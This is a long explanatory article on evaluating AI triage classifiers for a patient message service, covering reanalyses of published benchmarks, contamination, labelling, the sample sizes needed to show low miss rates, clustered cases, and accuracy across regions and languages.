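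Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 decision models, 14 open-weight and 2 proprietary, against two kinds of answer key. A decision model returns an answer from a fixed list, so a program can act on it directly. In this study, the answer included a probability for each triage category. The best models triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly and agreed with an existing triage algorithm in 56.1% of 10,000 real cases.

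The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a drop in accuracy from 72% in the laboratory to 56% in practice. The first is the share of correct answers on invented cases, while the second is the rate of agreement on real cases with an algorithm that also makes mistakes. If the algorithm were right in 80% of the real cases, a model that agreed with it in 56.1% could be right in 36% to 76% of them, depending on where the two disagreed. The real cases may well have been harder, but the 56.1% figure isn't enough to establish that.

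Bontrup's more hopeful result is about spotting emergencies early in a symptom questionnaire. From a patient's basic details, main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.87. With a 5% error margin, it could decide for or against an emergency for about half of the users. A buyer needs to know what the 5% is a share of. If it is a share of all decisions, and 1% of a service's messages are emergencies, a model that always answered "not an emergency" would miss every emergency and still be well within the margin. Bontrup recommends choosing the margin for each setting, and using the models to shorten questionnaires while keeping the existing triage software.

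### How four scenarios became 52% of emergencies

The most widely reported test of AI triage this year concerned a proprietary product, so its error rate is weak evidence about any open model. The argument that followed is still useful to buyers of open models. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, in *Nature Medicine*. They ran 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties in 16 versions each, for a total of 960 runs. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, the barriers to care and whether someone played down the symptoms.

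Press accounts disagree on how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies. Becker's Hospital Review reported that it did so in more than half of the cases that required emergency care. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* put the figure at 48%, and described the 960 runs as 960 scenarios. Using the data that the researchers released, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the published 51.6% to 33 of 64 runs in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The 48% is roughly the share of emergencies that the product recognised.

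Those 64 runs come from only four scenarios, the only ones for which the doctors' answer was unambiguously "emergency department now". Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Asthma runs accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 88% of the asthma runs and 16% of the diabetes runs, and 52% is the average of the two. With three diabetes scenarios and one asthma scenario, the same failure rates would have produced an overall figure of 34%. The four scenarios also don't include textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, which the product handled well.

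Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the original scenarios, one version of each, to six other commercial models. With the original wording and answer format, the models under-triaged the four emergency scenarios in 17% of responses, always on the asthma case that gave symptoms without measurements. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios as a patient might describe them and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the rewritten messages but required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%.

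In the free-form answers, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or the symptoms got worse. The scoring counted this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", and therefore as a failure. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers thought the asthma patient didn't clearly belong in the emergency department.

This reply leaves little support for the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. The researchers had no access to the product, only one doctor did the review, and they acknowledge that a different answer format may change the advice as well as its score. Recommending a doctor's appointment for a diabetic emergency in 5 of 32 runs would still be alarming if the prompts in those runs resemble what patients write.

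A second reanalysis also concerns thresholds. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and separately for a recommendation. All the models' probabilities ranked the patients very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly underlies ChatGPT Health, yet the product had recognised only 48% of the emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. The other models recognised 94 to 100% of the emergencies by default and sent 12 to 28% of the other patients.

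Telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by about half, without increasing needless referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against referring people, more than from an inability to recognise emergencies. They add that this doesn't explain all of it, because the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would allow at the same number of false alarms.

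An open model that returns only a label also has a built-in trade-off between misses and false alarms, and whoever fine-tuned it may not know what that trade-off is. Yamin and colleagues recommend that evaluations report the whole trade-off curve. A buyer can therefore ask for the scores on every test case and use them to work out the misses and false alarms at any threshold.

### Test cases the model has seen before

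A benchmark measures how a model handles new cases only if the model has not already seen the test cases. If its training data included the test messages and their answers, a problem called contamination, the model can partly remember them. Suppose a model has memorised 300 of 1,000 test emergencies and recognises 85% of the other 700. It will score 89.5%, so its buyer will expect it to miss 105 of every 1,000 new emergencies, when it will actually miss about 150.

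Checking whether a model saw test material during training is hard when developers don't release the training text. *TrialJev* says it can't rule out that Jev had seen text related to its benchmark. Zhang and colleagues point out that their processed cases aren't public, which lowers the risk. The risk is now higher for the ChatGPT Health scenarios because the researchers released them with the doctors' answers, so any model trained since then may have learned both.

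Fine-tuning creates another route for test material to leak into training, and the organisation can control this one. If a patient writes three times about the same chest pain and the developer divides the messages at random, two may end up in the training examples and the third in the test. Examples written by a larger model, like most of those behind ajvikram's triage model, cause a similar problem, because test cases from the same source will share its phrasing. The usual remedy is to keep all of a patient's messages on one side of the split and to test on messages from a later period. Messages that arrived after the base model's release also can't have been in its original training text.

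Aljohani and colleagues appear to have kept their 353 test records out of the training data, since these and the 117,247 training records add up to the 117,600 visits they started with. But a child who came to the hospital twice could be in both sets, unless they separated the records by child. They compared ten training stages on the test records, and their best figure comes from the sixth and seventh. Choosing the best of several results on a test makes the winner look a little better than it is, even if the model wasn't trained on any of the test cases. Making the choice on a separate set of cases avoids this.

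### What a benchmark is good for

A benchmark can rule out a plausible design without putting patients at risk. Aljohani and colleagues used old records to test two changes to their fine-tuned model. When several copies of the model, each with a different role, voted on the urgency level, under-triage rose from 13% to 25%. Giving the model passages from the official triage handbook cut under-triage to 5%, but the model then rated 61% of the children too urgent.

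Benchmarks also help developers choose a candidate model. After full fine-tuning, all eight of Zhang and colleagues' models matched the recorded level in 61 to 66% of cases, and the smallest, with 1 billion weights, did slightly better than the largest, with 8 billion. A hospital planning a similar project could reasonably start with a small model and cheap hardware. A public test also lets other people check the work. Without the released scenarios, nobody outside Mount Sinai could have found that the 52% depended on two diseases.

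A model that fails on tidy, complete records is unlikely to work on real messages, but a model that does well on them may still fail. In the developer's test, the health service's model missed 2 of 20 emergencies. A model that met the 2.5% limit would miss two or more about one time in eleven, so the result doesn't rule the model out. But it is reason enough to keep the automatic replies switched off while the service collects emergencies from its own inbox.

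## Building a local test set large enough to show that misses are rare

A local test set is a collection of labelled cases from the place and period in which the classifier will work. The health service's inbox receives about 1,000 messages about emergencies every month, but nobody has labelled them, and finding them is most of the work in building the test set. The National Academies note that machine learning developers usually assume the data already exist, whereas safety engineers specify what data they need and how good the data must be.

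### Sampling real messages

The service should draw messages at random from everything that reached the inbox, including messages that nurses closed without acting. Collecting only the messages that led to an ambulance would be quicker but would leave out every emergency the nurses overlooked, and a classifier trained on the nurses' decisions will probably overlook similar ones. The sample should also cover nights, weekends and, if possible, a whole year, because a sample from July will contain few messages about people poisoned by a faulty heater.

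The test set has to include incomplete and badly written messages. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, built a test of 300 messages from a public collection of online consultations. They first dropped messages shorter than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) or longer than 500, which removed under 2% of the collection. This filter would drop "cant breathe pls help", so although it is a reasonable way to remove junk, it can also remove emergencies, because people who are short of breath are likely to write short messages. The service can safely leave out only messages that its written conditions exclude, such as photographs.

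The test also needs a rule for unusable answers from the classifier. When a model's answer matched none of the four permitted labels, Zhou and Li left that case out of the scores, which affected at most 2.7% of any one model's answers. In a live service, each such case would be a message from a real person, so the test should count it as a miss unless the service already has a working way to pass these messages to a nurse.

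### Keeping training material out of the test

Testing on later messages and keeping all of a patient's messages on one side of the split stops most test cases from leaking into the training data. The service could train on messages up to the end of June, choose the threshold using messages from July and August, and test on messages from September onwards.

If a patient wrote in both June and September, the service should delete her messages from the training examples and keep her in the test set, because people who write often are part of the real traffic. The same applies to an accident that several witnesses report, or a standard message that a care home sends for every fall.

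The threshold needs to be chosen on separate months of data, because choosing it on the test cases would make the classifier look better than it is. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied software that detects cars from laser scans. They chose their thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another, whereas in an earlier paper they had used all the data to choose the thresholds and had none left to test them.

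The record around a message can also leak clues, such as a nurse's reply or a tag reading "ambulance sent". Zhou and Li used doctors' replies to find likely emergencies but did not show the replies to the models.

### Deciding which messages were emergencies

At least two clinicians should label each message without seeing each other's labels, the classifier's score or what the nurse decided at the time. A third can settle disagreements. Similarly, in the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, three physicians classified each scenario separately before agreeing on an answer.

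Even so, half of the 60 scenarios in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) had two acceptable answers, according to its supplement. In 24 of them, the physicians accepted either "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" or "go to the emergency department". These borderline scenarios included appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a transient ischaemic attack (a mini-stroke). Only four scenarios were clear emergencies. A service that drops every disputed message will also end up with a small and easy test. It can avoid this by deciding beforehand to count disputed messages as emergencies, or by reporting the miss rate both with and without them counted that way.

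Using a larger model to do the labelling is risky. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label their messages, then changed 38% of its labels when they reviewed the 300 test cases. They also fine-tuned BioBERT, an open medical language model, on 700 of Sonnet's labels that nobody had reviewed, and it recognised only 7 of the 26 emergencies in the test. The poor labels may not fully explain this, since only 91 of the training examples were labelled as emergencies. No clinician settled the test labels either. The researchers also didn't keep their separate first judgements, which would have taken no extra work, so they couldn't report how often they had agreed.

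The labels then need checking against what happened to the patients, using ambulance records, hospital admissions and deaths over the following days. A man who wrote about indigestion and had a heart attack that night was an emergency, even if both clinicians thought his message harmless. The service derived its limit of 2.5% from preventable deaths, so his case belongs in the count. Outcomes should be used only to add emergency labels, not to remove them, since a patient may have recovered because help came quickly.

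When emergencies are rare, even a small rate of labelling errors can badly distort the measured miss rate. Suppose the clinicians wrongly mark one in 1,000 harmless messages as an emergency. In a month with 99,000 harmless messages and 1,000 real emergencies, that adds 99 false emergencies to the test set. A perfect classifier would rightly leave all 99 unflagged, but it would appear to miss 9% of emergencies.

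The developer will then want to re-examine the apparent misses, which is fair, but re-examining only those would correct the labelling errors that count against the classifier and leave the ones that favour it. It is better to have every message labelled as an emergency checked again by reviewers who don't know which ones the classifier missed.

### Fixing the pass mark and using the set once

Before anyone runs the classifier on the test set, the service should record the classifier's version and threshold, the definition of an emergency, how many emergencies the set contains and the most misses it will accept. It should also set a limit on false alarms, because a classifier could avoid every miss by flagging everything.

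Each additional attempt gives a bad classifier another chance to pass. Suppose the rule is no misses among 119 emergencies. A classifier that misses 2.5% of emergencies passes about 5% of the time. If the developer tries ten equally bad versions, each on 119 fresh emergencies, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the same 119 creates a different problem. A developer who reads the missed messages and adds similar ones to the training data is training the model for that test. After a version fails, the set is still useful for development, but the next version should be tested on new emergencies.

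Testers may also be tempted to keep adding cases and stop when the result looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a legitimate way to do this. Its method sets an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and recalculates the bound as results come in. The bound is wide enough that, with high probability, the true chance never exceeds it during testing, so testers can stop as soon as the bound falls below their limit. For the health service, fixing the number of emergencies in advance is simpler.

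### How many emergencies the set needs

In the developer's benchmark, the model flagged 18 of 20 emergencies. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 68% to 99%, so the model could plausibly miss as few as one emergency in 100 or as many as nearly a third.

The size of a better test follows from one line of probability. If a classifier misses a share p of emergencies, and the emergencies in the test are independent of each other, the chance that it catches all n of them is

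(1 − p)^n

For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A classifier that misses 5% or more would therefore get through 59 emergencies without a miss less than one time in 20. When a classifier does get through, testers say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. To find the number for any other limit, they set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

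If the service is willing to accept one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

Adding a further term allows for two misses. The smallest numbers that satisfy these conditions are:

| To show a miss rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

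Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n emergencies without a miss is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work from emergency medicine that recommends this rule or exact binomial intervals, because the usual bell-curve approximation can fail when events are rare or absent. With no misses, that approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A lower confidence level requires fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control software, gives 45 trials without a failure for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.

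These numbers count only emergencies, so the test set requires labelling many more messages. If 1% of messages are emergencies, a team would need to label about 5,900 random messages to find 59 emergencies, or about 11,900 to find 119.

A test set of only the minimum size in the table will also reject many good classifiers. A classifier that misses 1% of emergencies is well within the 2.5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of catching all 119 in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore chooses the number of test cases to limit both possible errors, passing a bad system and failing a good one. If the service allows up to six misses among 471 emergencies, a classifier at the 2.5% limit still has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one that misses 1% has an 80% chance.

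The lower threshold considered earlier, which misses 20 emergencies in 1,000, also meets the limit, but it would pass this test only about 17% of the time. Reliably showing that a 2% miss rate is below the 2.5% limit requires roughly 5,600 emergencies, more than five months' worth. The service would do better to lower the threshold further, aim for a 1% miss rate and find out whether its dispatchers can cope with the extra false alarms.

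### Labelling fewer harmless messages

Finding 471 emergencies by random sampling means labelling about 47,100 messages. If two clinicians each spend a minute on every message, that takes about 1,570 hours. Enriched sampling reduces this work by labelling a larger share of the messages that are likely to be emergencies. Each labelled message then represents a known number of messages, called its weight, which is one divided by the chance that the service would select it.

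Suppose the service divides a month's messages by whether they contain alarm words such as "chest pain" or "unconscious":

| | With alarm words | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the month | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Share that clinicians label | 1 in 2 | 1 in 18 |
| Emergencies they find | 400 | 11 |
| Misses by the classifier | 4 | 2 |
| Weight of each case | 2 | 18 |
| Estimated misses in the month | 8 | 36 |

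The clinicians have labelled only 10,000 messages and found 411 emergencies. The classifier missed 6 of them, or 1.5%, which looks comfortable. But that figure describes the enriched sample. Weighted back to the inbox, the estimate is

(4 × 2 + 2 × 18) / (400 × 2 + 11 × 18) = 44 / 998 = 4.4%

which is well over the limit. This pattern is likely in practice, because a message without alarm words is hard for the classifier for the same reason that it is hard for the word search.

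The weighted estimate is also much less certain than an estimate from 411 emergencies would normally be. Two messages account for most of it, and the sample sizes in the earlier table no longer apply. Even if the classifier had caught all 11 emergencies in the second group, its miss rate there could be as high as 24%. That group contains about 200 emergencies a month, so the service could not rule out 48 misses a month, nearly twice its limit.

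A better way to find emergencies is to also label every message whose sender went to hospital within a few days. This finds emergencies however the patients described them, and leaves fewer among the messages the service samples at a low rate. The service still has to label some of those messages at random to estimate how many emergencies remain.

Zhou and Li used keywords in patients' messages and phrases in doctors' replies that urged quick action to include more emergencies in their sample. Emergencies made up 8.7% of their test set. Because of this enrichment, their scores would need weighting before anyone applied them to ordinary traffic.

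### Sixty-four out of sixty-four

In March, the company August AI (2026) announced that its proprietary health assistant had correctly identified all 64 emergency cases in the benchmark on which ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 52%. The company ran the evaluation itself. If the 64 cases were independent, the formula above would put the miss rate below 4.6% with 95% confidence.

The 64 cases are not independent. The benchmark's supplement confirms that they are four scenarios in 16 variants each, with the same illness in all 16. If we count each scenario as one independent case, a perfect result only puts the miss rate below 53%. Even four is an overcount, because the scenarios describe two patients, one with asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. With two independent cases, the upper limit on the miss rate is 78%.

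ChatGPT Health's own results show how closely the variants go together. It under-triaged 13 and 15 of the 16 variants in the two asthma scenarios, and 5 and 0 in the two diabetes scenarios. If each run had been an independent draw with a 52% chance of failure, each scenario would have had about eight failures. Statisticians allow for such clustering with the formula

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

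where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The four counts give a ρ of about 0.62, so the 64 runs carry about as much information as six independent cases, and six cases without a miss put the miss rate below 39%. An estimate of ρ from four clusters is very rough, and August AI's product may behave differently, but any plausible value leaves far fewer than 64 cases.

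In the same supplement, ChatGPT Health has an even better-looking perfect score, having recommended the emergency department in all 128 runs on strokes, severe allergic reactions, bacterial meningitis and torn aortas. Treating those runs as independent would put its miss rate for emergencies below 2.3%, but it under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma runs. Testing four diseases 32 times each gives almost no information about a fifth. August AI's product may be excellent, but its perfect score is similarly limited because it covers only two patients.

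Patel and Jung had the same problem with laser scans from cars. Successive scans in one recording show nearly the same street, so they counted their data both by scan and by recording. When they treated every scan as independent, they had enough data to conclude that some detectors no longer met their target in rain or at a distance. When they counted whole recordings, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that a detector met any of the targets they considered.

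In a message service, the cluster is usually a patient or an incident. If one woman writes five times during the same asthma attack, the service should count her messages as one emergency. A test with 471 emergencies therefore needs 471 separate episodes, preferably from different people.

### No severe misses among 26 emergencies

Zhou and Li's result is sounder in this respect, because its emergencies came from separate messages. At their best settings, four language models, two of them open, made no severe under-triage errors (two or more levels too low on a four-level scale), so none sent an emergency to a routine appointment or to self-care. With 26 emergencies, the upper limit on the rate of such misses is 11%.

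The published confidence interval for the severe error rate is 0% to 0%. Zhou and Li calculated it with the bootstrap, a method that draws many new samples from the observed cases and measures how much the result varies. Since none of the 26 cases was a severe error, none of the new samples could contain one. Zhou and Li warn that a zero in a sample this small does not guarantee safety.

If a service alerted a dispatcher to the top two levels, the models would have missed none of the 26 emergencies. If it alerted only to the top level, the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would have missed 9, and an open Llama model with 8 billion weights would have missed 15.

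### Failure rates too low to test

With effort, the health service can test enough emergencies to show that its miss rate is below its 2.5% limit, but stricter limits soon become impractical to test. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 emergencies without a miss, which is three months' worth for the service. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for errors in reading financial documents. For one in 10,000, the service would need about 30,000 emergencies, or two and a half years' worth, and if it sampled messages at random, clinicians would have to label three million to find that many. For one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of about three billion runs without a failure.

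Engineers had this argument about aircraft software more than 30 years ago, when some civil aircraft equipment had to fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the same (1 − p)^n and considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

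They considered two ways round this and rejected both. The first was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but in one set of published data, finding the last fault before the software reached the target would take about 340,000 years. The second was to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But showing that the failures are independent takes as much testing as the whole system would have needed. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the best known on the question, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence predicts. For the same reason, a service that runs two different classifiers can't multiply their miss rates to find how often both will miss.

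Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering a broader range of evidence. They found that testing, extrapolation from past repairs, redundancy and good engineering practice each support only limited claims. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these often still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini still thought that risk should be stated in numbers, and that society might have to accept a less strict requirement openly or do without the system.

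*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, while another part of the standard states that it is very difficult to show the reliability that level requires through such testing.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests, and the health service partly fits it. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A classifier that takes under a second per message could process a year's traffic in about two weeks. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also determine whether each answer is right, and for the service this takes nearly all the time.

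Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether a test would recognise a failure. If clinicians mislabel one emergency in 100, testing on more messages cannot show that a classifier misses only one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

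### Evidence from before the test

Other researchers have replied that the most pessimistic calculations assume no prior knowledge of the software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk.

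Conservative Bayesian inference is a more formal reply. An assessor states how confident she is, before testing, that the system meets a demanding goal. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit her statement. Let b be the limit, ε the stricter goal and θ the assessor's prior confidence that the miss rate is ε or lower. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining doubt just above b. After n emergencies without a miss, her confidence that the classifier meets the limit is then at least

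θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With b = 2.5% and ε = 0.5%, an assessor who starts out 80% confident needs 77 emergencies without a miss to reach 95% confidence, compared with 119 from testing alone. If she starts out 50% confident, she needs about 145. Prior evidence therefore shortens the test only if it is strong. The 95% here differs a little from the 95% in the earlier table, because it is the assessor's degree of belief rather than a property of the test.

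The worst case also depends on the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to self-driving cars, warns that the least favourable beliefs for one claim, such as a limit on the failure rate, are not the least favourable for another, such as a period without failures.

The method is less reliable if the test cases may be related. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become even less confident after a long run of successes. If results come in streaks, even a poor system can pass a long test that falls in a good streak. In some of their scenarios, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would, presumably because isolated failures suggest that results don't come in streaks. This is another reason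 for the service to spread its sample over a year instead of taking 471 emergencies from one flu season.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists evidence that could justify 80% confidence before the test: extensive successful operation elsewhere, parts of the code that engineers have analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process, including the developers' expertise. A fine-tuned open model has little of this. Engineers can't check billions of weights as they would check a short program, and the developer's benchmark, with 2 misses in 20, gives more reason for doubt than for confidence. The best prior evidence would come from another health service that had run the same version for a year and followed up the patients whose messages the model didn't flag. Until the developer can name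 one, the service should plan to label all 471 emergencies.

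## Checking accuracy region by region

The 471 emergencies would come from the health service's five regions in proportion to their traffic, so about 235 would be from the city but only 24 from the islands. The result would be a good guide to the classifier's accuracy in the city but a very poor one for the islands. The table below breaks down by region the month in which the classifier caught 900 of 1,000 emergencies.

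| Region | Emergencies | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| Suburbs | 250 | 230 | 20 | 8% |
| Farmland | 120 | 106 | 14 | 12% |
| Mountains | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Islands | 50 | 29 | 21 | 42% |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The classifier is eight times as likely to miss an emergency on the islands as one in the city. The islands have so few emergencies that missing all 50 would lower its overall sensitivity only from 90% to 87%. A better classifier could also do much worse on the islands and still meet the service's limit of a 2.5% overall miss rate. If it missed 1% of emergencies in the other four regions and 30% on the islands, its overall miss rate would be 2.45%.

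### Why accuracy differs between places

Machine learning methods traditionally assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. The National Academies write that these methods break down when the distribution changes. Moving a model to another region can change the distribution in several ways. Let x be a message, let y be whether it is an emergency, and let P_A and P_B be the probabilities in regions A and B.

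The mix of cases may differ, which statisticians call covariate shift:

P_A(x) ≠ P_B(x), while P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x)

The same message is equally likely to be an emergency in either region, but some kinds of message are more common in one region than in the other. If the classifier catches 96% of heart attacks and 60% of farm accidents, it catches 92% of the two combined in a region with nine heart attacks for every farm accident, and 78% in a region with equal numbers of each.

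The base rate may differ, which is known as label shift or prior shift:

P_A(y) ≠ P_B(y), while P_A(x | y) = P_B(x | y)

If one region has more emergencies than another but people describe them the same way in both, the miss rate stays the same while the share of alarms that are correct changes. With the sensitivity and specificity in the service's first table, that share rises from 15% to 27% if the base rate doubles and falls to 8% if it halves. The right decision about a message can change too. A message with a 0.5% chance of being an emergency where the base rate is 1% has about a 1.5% chance where the base rate is 3%, above the 1% threshold derived from the costs.

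Finally, the same words may mean something else, which is concept shift:

P_A(y | x) ≠ P_B(y | x)

On the coast, "Headache and feeling sick since yesterday" usually means a virus or a hangover. From someone who has just arrived at a ski resort at 3,500 metres, it could mean altitude sickness, which can kill. A different base rate also changes P(y | x), but the correction to the odds described earlier is the same for every message. Concept shift affects only some messages, and the service needs labelled local cases to find out which.

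### Languages and scripts

Open models tend to lose more accuracy than proprietary ones in languages with little online text. *HealMed* (2026) compares 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, with translations that medical experts checked. On the questions with fixed answers, the five proprietary models averaged 79 to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while the best open model averaged 60%. An open Qwen model with 72 billion weights and an open Gemma model with 27 billion both scored about 65% overall, but the Qwen model scored 27 points lower in those three languages than in the other six, and the Gemma model only 10 points lower. Models specialised in medicine had gaps of 14 to 21 points, so medical training alone didn't close the gap. The questions were exam-style rather than triage, and nobody had fine-tuned the models on local messages.

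If a service has few messages in some language, machine-translating its English test set would leave too much uncertainty for a test with a limit of 2.5%. In *HealMed*, experts' corrections to machine translations changed scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu by an average of 4 to 6 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Real messages also differ from standard text in ways that a translation wouldn't reproduce. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, tested eight models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation. More than 80% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters instead of Hindi's own script. The models could answer "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". On a score that averages performance over the three labels, some models did up to 24 points worse on Latin letters in some languages. The averages for the four best models,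 two of them open, give a more complicated picture:

| | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labelled "emergency" | 67% | 65% |
| Emergencies labelled "insufficient information" | 12% | 19% |
| Emergencies labelled "non-emergency" | 21% | 15% |
| Harmless messages labelled "emergency" or "insufficient information" | 17% | 33% |

If a nurse reads every message labelled "insufficient information", the models miss more of the emergencies in native script, while messages in Latin letters take up more of the nurses' time. If those messages get an automatic reply instead, the miss rates for the two scripts are about the same, at 33% and 35%. Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors among the organisation's 41 million users, but that figure includes errors of every kind, not just missed emergencies.

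As a remedy, they also tried having the model rewrite each message in clean native script before judging it. For GPT-4o, this raised the overall score on messages in Latin letters from 76% to 78% but cut the share of emergencies it recognised from 64% to 52%. An open Qwen model recognised slightly more emergencies overall with the rewriting, but fewer in Punjabi and Kannada. Rewriting only the messages that the model had first labelled "insufficient information" worked better, and raised the share of emergencies GPT-4o recognised to 69%.

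A model may understand a language well and still give different advice in it. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave the proprietary model Gemini 3.5 Flash the same case in six languages: a patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. The model rated the severity at about 8 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and never in Hindi or Japanese. When Wong added a sentence placing the patient in the United States, the rate in Hindi rose to 73%. Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language and applies that country's customs. Wong therefore recommends stating the patient's location in the prompt.

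The guess may suit a patient in Tokyo, but it could harm a Hindi speaker in San Francisco. It also can't fully explain the differences between languages, because the six rates still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every prompt placed the patient in the United States. The experiment covers a single ambiguous case with 30 runs per condition, and no doctor judged which advice was right. The method is still useful because it needs no labelled emergencies. The health service could ask native speakers to write the same 50 messages in each of its languages and then compare the scores.

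Place names can mislead a classifier too. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025) deals with classifiers of disaster tweets that pick up locations, search keywords and numbers from past events, which makes them less reliable on new ones. If a ferry accident off one island produced 30 of the service's training examples, its model may have learned that the island's name means an emergency and that the names of quiet islands mean there is none. Swapping the place names in test messages would show whether it has.

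*Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) uses a stricter test. The researchers fine-tuned a model on all the disasters in their data except one, then tested it on that one. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights scored 0.69 at finding reports of damage and other impacts, compared with 0.49 before fine-tuning and 0.60 for an untuned model with 70 billion. (The score, F1, is 1 for a model that finds every impact and reports nothing else.) The health service can do the same by training on four of its regions and testing on the fifth. This gives an idea of how the classifier would do in a place it has never seen, but it doesn't replace testing there.

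### Earthquake alerts in Turkey

The failure of Google's Android Earthquake Alerts in Turkey is a well-documented case of a system failing disastrously in one place despite good average figures. The system is proprietary and contains no language model. It uses the motion sensors in phones to detect an earthquake's first waves, estimates the magnitude and warns people before the stronger waves arrive.

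On 6 February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system estimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in south-east Turkey at no more than 4.9. Each step of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as the system estimated. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, Google could have sent 10 million people its loudest alert, "Take Action", with up to 35 seconds' warning, but it sent only 469 of these alerts. The earthquake struck at 4:17 in the morning, and another half a million people got a quieter alert that doesn't override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. More than 55,000 people died in this earthquake and a second one later that day.

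Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". BBC reporters spent months looking for people in the affected towns who had received the loud alert before the first earthquake, and found none. Google's researchers published an account of the failure in *Science* more than two years after the earthquakes.

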